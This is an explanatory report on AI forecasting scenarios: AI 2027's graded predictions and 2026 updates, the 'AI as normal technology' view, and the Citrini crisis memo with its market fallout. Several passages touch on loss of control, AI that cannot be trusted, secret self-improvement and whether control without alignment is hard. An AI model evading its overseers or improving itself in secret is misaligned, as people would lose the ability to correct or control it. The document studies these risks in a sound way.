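The authors used the overall pace to adjust their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

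Several choices affect the score. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. Without that grouping, the predictions have a mean score of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The score for coding time horizons is 1.04 against a typical run of the April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the faulty graph that readers originally saw. The estimated speed-up of AI research fell behind mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025.

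The qualitative grades are even more subjective, and the authors assigned them themselves. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They gave themselves credit for describing AI training in a way that was already accurate at publication, though they acknowledged that this was an easy one. They were also unsure whether to count the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts, against their prediction that such extreme incidents had stopped. An independent grader might reach a different total, but would find it hard to deny that the broad picture of 2025, with useful but unreliable coding agents and rapidly rising revenue, was good.

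### New dates and a new method in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each brought their median date for automated coding forward again, by roughly a year and a half, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). They now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, and the latest coding agents had impressed them.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) followed on 16 August, with slightly earlier dates and a revised pace of 70–90% of AI 2027's. At 75% of that pace, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The update defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The new pace isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the update excludes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss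 on SWE-bench, and the computing power predictions for late 2025.

AI 2027's worst error by August was about public attention to AI, though its authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. The story also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. They considered their estimate of China's technical lag, about six months, basically right.

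They also reduced their reliance on the time horizon, acknowledging that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *U\** the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

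d × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and a date around May 2028. But he treats 1.04, a figure from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Starting from 1.04 gives about 44 months and a date in spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff found an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would imply an earlier date, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

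Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August forecasts also now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. A planner who wants to know when something will actually happen has to account for the chance that governments will slow it. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines by late November.

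### FutureSearch's dissent

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed estimates to AI 2027's timelines research in 2025 and was the most cautious of the forecasters, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. Its forecasters expected bottlenecks in research and development, commercial incentives at the leading companies and government intervention to slow progress. Commercial incentives could slow research because chips that serve paying customers can't run experiments at the same time. The February grades partly fit this argument, since revenue was ahead of the story and the speed-up of research was behind it.

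A year later, FutureSearch found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and the news. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become a powerful hacker as a side effect of getting better at coding, much as Agent-1 does in the story. Anthropic restricted it to about 40 organisations, while the fictional company OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret. The American government had also become closely involved with AI companies, though in a different way. In the story, OpenBrain gets on well with the Pentagon and sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain military terms, and a judge blocked the decision.

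FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details came true. Someone who reads a long story alongside a year of news will notice the matches more easily than the events that never happened, so the parallels deserve less weight than the quantitative grades. FutureSearch revised its forecast modestly, from 2032 to 2031. It still regarded all three obstacles as real but was less sure how much they would slow development. Since August, the third has also been outside what Kokotajlo and Lifland are forecasting, so the two groups still differ partly because they are forecasting different things.

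### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project also wants others to use detailed stories to test policies. Its paper *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes taking one policy and writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, whereas scenario planning explores many futures. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is still acting in their own interests. If the writer can't find such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw. Finding one is only a minimum requirement, because a plausible story may still be unlikely.

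One example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In October 2027 of the story, OpenBrain must choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China, and the threat of lawsuits does little to change that choice. The method also exposed a mistake in the group's planning. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, so they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop verification technology.

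Retraining is another example. Suppose a ministry offers programmers a one-year course in directing AI research, starting in March 2027. In AI 2027, AI surpasses the best human researchers that August, seven months before the students finish. If AI took five times as long from the start of the course to reach that point, the students would have about a year of useful work after graduating. If AI spread as slowly as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, the course might be a good investment. Testing a policy against a single scenario can show how it would fail, but a ministry needs other scenarios, and some idea of their probability, before it rejects the policy.

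The AI Futures Project recognises this danger, including the tendency of a detailed story to seem too likely, and recommends robust policies. It used the same method to present its own proposals in *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published on 9 July. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the plan and dismiss the belief that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

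## AI as a normal technology: planning for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will change society only as many organisations learn to use it, which they expect to take decades. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027, in which one company builds the systems that transform the world and uses them internally. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, with people still in control, not because they think its effects will be minor.

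The essay explains how AI comes to affect society, but it isn't a scenario in the strict sense. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the AI 2027 team presses them to describe 2035 or 2045. They decline because they don't think anyone can usefully forecast in that much detail. A planner could still use their account to write the future missing from the British set, in which AI is excellent but adoption is slow.

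### From better models to reorganised work

The account has four stages, which Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates with software engineering.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Models write code more accurately | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | Coding agents make the models useful to programmers | Turning an unreliable model into a dependable tool |
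| Early adoption | Programmers learn how to direct and check the agents | Learning and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Companies might write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising firms, retraining people and changing laws |

Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software, where people took up AI early. The argument for gradual change has four premises:

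1. AI helps or harms people when someone uses it, not when a company develops it.
2. Using it well requires products, skills and new ways of organising work, all of which take time.
3. Many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, in regulation, institutions and knowledge that workers have never written down, so a better model doesn't remove them.
4. Reorganising work around earlier technologies took decades, and AI has not removed the causes of that delay.

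If all four are true, the economy will change gradually even if AI improves very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't treat how impressive a new model is as evidence for or against their view.

The argument for slow change depends mostly on the claim that better models leave the later obstacles in place. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineering to begin with. Engineers also have to decide what to build, then test it, maintain it and take responsibility for it. Suppose a project takes 30 hours, ten of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 21 hours and the engineer is about 1.4 times as productive. If the coding took no time at all, the engineer would still be only 1.5 times as productive.

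But this result holds only if AI helps little with the rest of the work. If AI also halved the other 20 hours, the project would take 11 hours and productivity would nearly triple. The argument therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes, because more capable AI could also speed up the remaining work.

### Forty years of electric factories

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. The benefits came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, so they could lay out the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. Narayanan says all this took 40 years.

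The economic historian Paul David measured the delay between electrification and faster productivity growth, and Buteau summarises his findings in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about forty years to reach half, and productivity growth did not accelerate sharply until the 1920s. DeLong finds the same pattern with computers in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*.

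Some of that delay has no equivalent for AI. Power companies had to build stations and lines, and factories had to buy motors, but anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it speeds up diffusion only slightly because reorganisation was always the slow part. David's figures don't show how much of the forty years was spent on wiring and how much on learning, so they support a lag between AI's capabilities and its effects more strongly than they support a lag of decades.

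### Where mistakes are dangerous

Adoption is slower still where an error can kill someone. The essay's medical example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged cases the doctor already suspected. The British magazine Prospect describes another of the essay's examples, self-driving cars, which took much longer to develop than expected because many unusual situations arise on real roads.

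Narayanan's team has since tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time at 70% of its tasks, and an employer could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone would have to check everything. The team found that existing agent benchmarks give both agents the same score. METR's results for GPT-5 showed a mix of the two patterns. The team's measure of reliability also covers whether an agent copes with small changes, recognises its own failures and avoids irreversible mistakes. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

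AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that safety concerns will delay adoption for decades. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, which people often cite as evidence that it is spreading fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this use included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures support their reading of 2024, but they are weak evidence of what doctors do with the much better models of 2026.

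Software has few regulatory barriers, so caution about safety can't explain slow change there. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that if AI caused mass layoffs once it became good enough, the lack of barriers would have made software companies among the first to make them. Narayanan adds that every company they examined that had blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure. This is good evidence against sudden mass dismissals so far, but layoff records don't include the junior programmers a firm decides not to hire. In several of the British scenarios, junior jobs are the first to disappear.

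### Firms, profits and revenue in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, it would get there in about three and a half. Electric motors took roughly two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half.

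The comparison overstates AI's progress, though, because David measured how much of the work electricity did, while the Census figure counts a firm even if it uses AI for only one small task. For a sense of the difference, Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, include an older estimate that people used AI in 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The Census survey is evidence that early adoption is fairly quick, but it can't show whether adaptation has begun.

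McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring that. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is what one would expect if companies had adopted agents without reorganizing work around them, as factories first did with electric motors. But competition may also be passing the savings on to customers, early spending may be cancelling them out, or the agents may not be much use. The 37% figure also ignores the size of the effect, so it would not change if profits grew at firms already reporting one.

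AI companies' revenue is the hardest evidence to reconcile with slow diffusion. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Reuters reported the same month, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Customers don't usually increase their spending that fast on something they barely use. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, and some of it comes from software companies building their own products.

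The two companies' combined revenue is also only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 2% within three years, which few economists would call slow. A planner could treat such growth as an early warning that the normal-technology view is wrong.

So far, spending has grown very fast, use has spread at a moderate pace, and there is little sign of higher profits. This fits the four stages well, but it also fits AI 2027, in which unemployment stays within its historic range until late 2027. A planner therefore can't use the 2026 figures to tell which account is right.

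### When experts expect AGI

Many experts also expect AI to develop more slowly than AI companies expect. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

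In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, judged by whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The experts therefore in effect gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, and their median date without the assumption would be later.

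The institute's own findings are a reason to move these dates earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Earlier forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). People who underestimate benchmark scores may still be right about AGI, since exam problems are much easier to score than a lawyer's or manager's whole job. But after errors in the same direction, 2050 looks more like a late estimate than a central one.

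These forecasts support Narayanan and Kapoor's view less than they seem to. The panel estimated when AI would become capable enough, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if that happens soon. A labour ministry that accepts the 2050 date still needs to know how quickly employers will use the AI they already have.

### Resilience instead of one chokepoint

The essay examines accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, according to its outline, which Stephens quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, job losses and concentrated power, harms that could be severe even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Narayanan gives the example of AI that owns companies and hires and fires people. He considers that future a disaster for human dignity and democracy whether or not the AI is aligned.

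Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two ways to prepare. Nonproliferation means keeping the most capable AI in a few trusted hands, for example by licensing developers or banning freely downloadable models. Resilience means strengthening society to withstand and recover from harm from any source. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that nonproliferation worked tolerably for nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Its main techniques are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best private ones. If a cheaper training method let everyone else catch up, a country that had relied on restrictions would have no other defence.

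Restrictions can also make other harms worse. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the effort to keep AI safe leaves a few people with enormous power. Someone who considers loss of control the main danger might accept that outcome. But if AI is a normal technology, the restrictions would create a dangerous concentration of power to prevent a loss of control that wasn't going to happen.

Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the essay's four groups of resilience measures. One group protects democratic institutions and civil society, another builds the technical and legal capacity for other defences, a third helps however AI develops, and a fourth makes sense only if AI stays under human control. For cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay security experts to report them. For biological attacks,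 they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. Most of these measures are robust policies in the sense used earlier, since they would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that criminals don't have to retrain staff or wait for regulators. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help briefly. A hospital, for example, needs that time to fix its software, so resilience may depend on some restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that American governments have been poor at the patient, coordinated policymaking that resilience requires.

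Their confidence about controlling AI is harder to defend. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but the AI Security Institute's 2026 warning about current safety methods casts doubt on this. A government can adopt all their resilience measures without accepting their claim about control.

### What both sides would do now

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), after a workshop where some of them had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top human experts. They also agree that the world would not be normal if that happened within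 ten years. Both groups thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

Their policy recommendations for the present overlap considerably:

- AI companies should disclose their safety measures, capability trends and incidents, and let independent auditors test systems during and after training.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and safety researchers, and hire people who can track both what AI can do and how widely it is used.
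- Everyone should treat AI systems as possibly misaligned and keep them from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers and governments should invest in alignment research, but not rely on alignment as the only defence.
- Governments should help useful AI spread through the economy, and watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for researchers, even though both they and the AI 2027 team wanted it. The two groups disagree on what else to do. The AI 2027 team considers alignment essential for strong AGI because it expects other controls to fail, and AI 2040, from the same team, proposes that the United States and China slow AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on resilience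 and on removing obstacles to useful adoption.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens if AI takes over AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that AI would then improve rapidly at every ability that matters. Narayanan thinks such a system would mostly get better at tasks whose results a computer can check, and would still have to wait for things like clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. But he and Kapoor admit that success in automating AI research would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong. They are testing whether AI can do such research by giving agents problems that scientists have solved in work not yet published. Kirgis and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the agents did all the engineering in two such cases, but the original researchers rejected both results.

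## The Citrini scenario and the stock market

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) imagines employers reorganising work around AI in about two years, rather than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and causing a financial crisis. The small investment research firm published the story on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

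In the memo, AI damages the economy by doing everything its supporters hoped for, whereas investors had mostly worried that it would disappoint. Van Geelen and Shah call the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but like AI 2027 it gives many dates and figures that readers can check, such as American job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026. It also includes invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times.

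### From layoffs to a credit crisis

In the scenario, the trouble starts with software companies. AI agents have become so good at coding that customers can threaten to build their own programs, and one large company uses this threat to get 30% off when it renews a contract. Software firms also charge per user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. To protect their profits, the software firms lay off their own staff and buy more AI, and other companies with many office workers do the same.

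By 2027 AI agents also do people's shopping. They compare every delivery service and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express lose business because they relied on customers' habits, which agents don't share.

In the scenario, professionals who lose their jobs spend less. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 driving for Uber. Van Geelen and Shah say the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so they estimate that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. Companies that sell to these households then cut more staff and buy more AI, which van Geelen and Shah call a "feedback loop with no natural brake".

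In an ordinary recession, companies would also spend less on AI. To explain why the recession in their scenario is different, Van Geelen and Shah describe a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen. But the example contradicts their claim that every dollar saved on staff goes into AI, because the company saves $30 million on staff and spends only $15 million more on AI. The other $15 million goes to its owners or customers, who may spend it.

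The crisis spreads through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming the companies' subscription income would last. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. The losses should be contained because investors can't suddenly withdraw their money from such funds, but several of the largest fund managers also own life insurers and have invested policyholders' savings in these loans. Regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital, and share prices crash in November.

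Mortgages come next, because banks lent to professionals with excellent credit who could afford their homes at the time but no longer can. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. Late payments are rising but remain well below 2008 levels.

The financial chain is the most useful part of the memo for a regulator. The IMF workshop had noted that job losses could cause loan defaults, but van Geelen and Shah trace which lenders would suffer and how those lenders' losses would reach household savings. A regulator can check those links today without accepting the memo's dates.

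The memo's assumption about AI capability is less extreme than its assumption about how fast the crisis unfolds. By June 2028, the memo's AI agents handle research tasks that take people many weeks. Extrapolating even METR's slowest fit has AI completing tasks that take people three and a half weeks, with 50% success, by the end of 2027. But AI spreads much faster in the memo than the evidence suggests, because companies, shoppers and payment systems all change at nearly the same time.

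### Ghost GDP and a worked example

Van Geelen and Shah use "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". A data centre might do the work of 10,000 office workers, but it earns no wages to spend on lunch or holidays. Its owners spend money, but probably a smaller share of their income than the workers did.

In a hypothetical economy, workers earn 60 and spend 90% of it, while capital owners earn 40 and spend 50%. Consumption is 54 + 20 = 74. If AI shifts 10 of income from workers to capital owners, each group earns 50, and consumption falls to 45 + 25 = 70. People now spend 70% of all income, so total income would have to grow by about 5.7%, to 74/0.70 ≈ 105.7, to bring consumption back to 74.

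Someone also has to buy the rest of the economy's output. Before the shift, people saved 26, and businesses and households invested the same amount in things like factories, homes and data centres. Saving is now 30. The table shows what happens to output in different cases, leaving out foreign trade.

| Case (invented figures) | Consumption | Investment | Government purchases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
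| Before the shift | 74 | 26 | 0 | 100 |
| Investment does not change | 60.7 | 26 | 0 | 86.7 |
| Investment rises to match saving | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Government taxes capital by 8 and spends it | 66 | 26 | 8 | 100 |
| Income grows by 5.7% | 74 | 31.7 | 0 | 105.7 |

If investment does not change, firms sell 4 less and cut production by 4. That lowers incomes and cuts consumption by another 2.8, then by about 2, and so on until output has fallen by 13%, to 86.7. This is a severe slump and the worst case in the table, but output would fall further only if AI kept moving income from labour to capital or if investment fell.

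Taxes can prevent the slump, but the amount needed depends on how the government uses the money. If it buys goods and services itself, it needs to raise only 8. If it gives the money to workers, each unit adds only 0.4 to consumption, because the owners of capital would have spent half of it anyway, so the government has to return the full 10. *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop* (Brady, 2026) gives a political reason to expect some redistribution, since people who lose their incomes keep their votes. In the memo, the government is still considering proposals when unemployment passes 10%.

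Falling prices also help. If everything becomes 5.4% cheaper and total money income stays at 100, consumers can buy as much with 70 as they used to with 74. But lower prices don't reduce mortgage payments. Suppose the product manager pays $40,000 a year on her mortgage. Ignoring tax, she has $140,000 left for everything else before she loses her job and $5,000 afterwards. Her income has fallen by 75%, but her other spending has to fall by 96% unless she uses savings or stops paying the mortgage.

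High unemployment doesn't have to lower total consumption. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment is almost 12%, but output grows so much that consumption would still be about 22% higher than without AI, at the spending rates used above.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days after the memo appeared, Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It starts with the labour market. Unemployment was 4.28%, advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, and the share of people using AI at work every day had been stable. These figures count against the memo's claim that AI layoffs had already begun in early 2026, but they are weaker evidence about 2027, when most of the scenario's damage occurs.

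Flight also argues that van Geelen and Shah confuse technology that can improve itself with adoption that speeds itself up. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, spreading slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change. But adoption is still fast in the middle of an S-curve, and investors can't tell from its shape alone when that phase will come or how many jobs AI will have replaced by the time it ends.

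His more specific argument is that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would push up its price. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, firms would stop replacing people. The company in the memo saves $30 million in wages by buying $15 million more of AI, so the price of AI would have to double before the layoffs stopped saving money. A shortage of chips or electricity could cause that, but cheaper models would push the price down.

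Finally, Flight objects to ghost GDP on accounting grounds. Every unit of output is also income for someone, and national accounts count the spending that buys it, so output can't grow while consumption, investment, government spending and net exports all fall. This is a good objection to the phrase "ghost GDP", but not to the whole scenario, because the memo also has output falling, starting in early 2027. The accounts still balance in a recession, as they do in the example when output falls to 86.7.

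Flight concludes that a lasting collapse in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. Near-total replacement is too strict a condition, because in the example moving a tenth of income is enough to cause a slump if investment stays flat and the government does nothing.

Investment is the more important condition. Flight puts AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP. In the example, investment has to rise by 4% of total income, twice that amount, to prevent the slump. In Van Geelen and Shah's scenario, the largest data centre companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter in 2027. That is $600–800 billion a year, close to Flight's figure for 2026. They therefore assume, without stressing it, that this investment barely grows while AI transforms the economy. Some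 of any increase would also pay for chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, which would support demand there instead of in the United States.

### Krugman's exception for debt

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepts that AI could disrupt industries quickly, as streaming disrupted video rental shops. But he can't think of a case in which such disruption caused an economic crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. If AI makes some things cheaper, people who keep their jobs can afford more, and their extra spending can make up for reduced spending by people who lose theirs.

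Krugman allows one exception, when the people and firms that lose from AI have large debts and may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but much of the memo is an attempt to describe it, first with software loans and then with mortgages. The product manager's mortgage shows how the effect works for one household. To estimate its size for a whole country, regulators would need to know how many large loans depend on jobs and subscriptions that AI threatens, and how much those borrowers have saved.

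### Growth without higher wages

Wages can stagnate for a long time without a crash. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person grew but wages did not. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period the "Engels pause" after Friedrich Engels, who observed it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay* that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky mentioned the Engels pause to Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who thought it could support the Citrini scenario. Allen told Armstrong that he believes the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

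The comparison supports the memo's concern about who benefits from AI, but not the crash it describes, because British output kept growing. If output in the example rises from 100 to 120 and labour still earns 60, capital's income rises from 40 to 60. Consumption grows from 74 to 84, although workers have gained nothing. A government preparing only for a sudden crisis could miss this outcome for years, because it would not be visible in unemployment or share prices.

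### The sell-off of 23 February

On the Monday after the memo was published, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026). Shares of several companies in the memo fell much further, according to a CNN report quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026). Michael Burry, the investor who famously bet against American mortgages before 2008, had helped spread the memo on X, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*.

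| | Fall on 23 February | Other news that could explain some of it |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | New tariffs, tension in the Middle East |
| American Express | 7.2% | Earlier fears about AI, new tariffs |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Earlier fears about AI |
| KKR | 8.9% | Concern about funds that own or lend to software companies |
| IBM | 13.1% | A new coding tool from Anthropic |

Investors had many other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and over the weekend he threatened a temporary 15% tariff on all imports. *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Virginia Business, also lists tension in the Middle East and a winter storm that hit airline shares. It covers fears about AI but doesn't mention Citrini.

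Some of the AI news was also more concrete than the 2028 scenario. The market report *Stock Market Update* attributes IBM's fall to news that Anthropic's Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use. IBM had its worst day since 2000, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). KKR and similar firms were already under pressure because Blue Owl, an investment company, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

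Investors had also sold shares over AI before the memo existed. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*), which was more than it fell on the 23rd. American Express and DoorDash dropped more than six times as much as the index, so Van Geelen and Shah's memo probably contributed to their falls. The evidence that it moved the whole market is much weaker. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

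Fahrutdinov reports in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* that van Geelen told Bloomberg he would not have made the memo free if he had known how shares would react. He thought the memo had given investors already anxious about AI a worst case to focus on.

### What an author owes the market

Charging for the memo might have reduced its effect, but it would have been less fair. Subscribers who pay Citrini $999 a year could have sold their shares before everyone else read it. If an author expects a scenario to affect prices, publishing it to everyone at once is better.

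In the scenario itself, every author should also disclose relevant investments and say whether they plan to trade. They should then wait for a set period before trading. Bloomberg reported after the sell-off that Citrini held AI shares including Nvidia and Alphabet, and had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. That removes van Geelen's most obvious motive for frightening investors, but it doesn't make him neutral, because Nvidia is still reporting record revenue in the memo well after the software companies have got into trouble.

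Investments can show that an author believes what they write, but they also make it harder for the author to change their mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher known for predicting very fast progress, founded an investment fund called Situational Awareness. Hedgeweek reported that the fund later came under severe pressure when AI shares fell. Readers need to know about such interests to judge any later forecasts. The same applies to critics such as Citadel Securities, which makes its money from trading and states that its reply is not investment research.

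Van Geelen and Shah labelled their scenario clearly at the top, but an invented Bloomberg headline about Mastercard's results can easily circulate without that label. Marking each invented headline as fictional would have taken little effort. Rough probabilities would also have helped readers who mistook a worst case for a forecast.

These duties should concern honesty and conflicts of interest, not whether prices fall. If authors were held responsible for every drop in the market, they would avoid writing about the failures that regulators most need to consider.

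### Betting on the scenario

Three days after the memo appeared, Kalshi, an American prediction market, let traders bet on whether the scenario would happen. A "yes" contract pays out if at least three of five things happen in data published before July 2028:

- Unemployment rises above 10%.
- The S&P 500 falls more than 30% below its level when the market opened.
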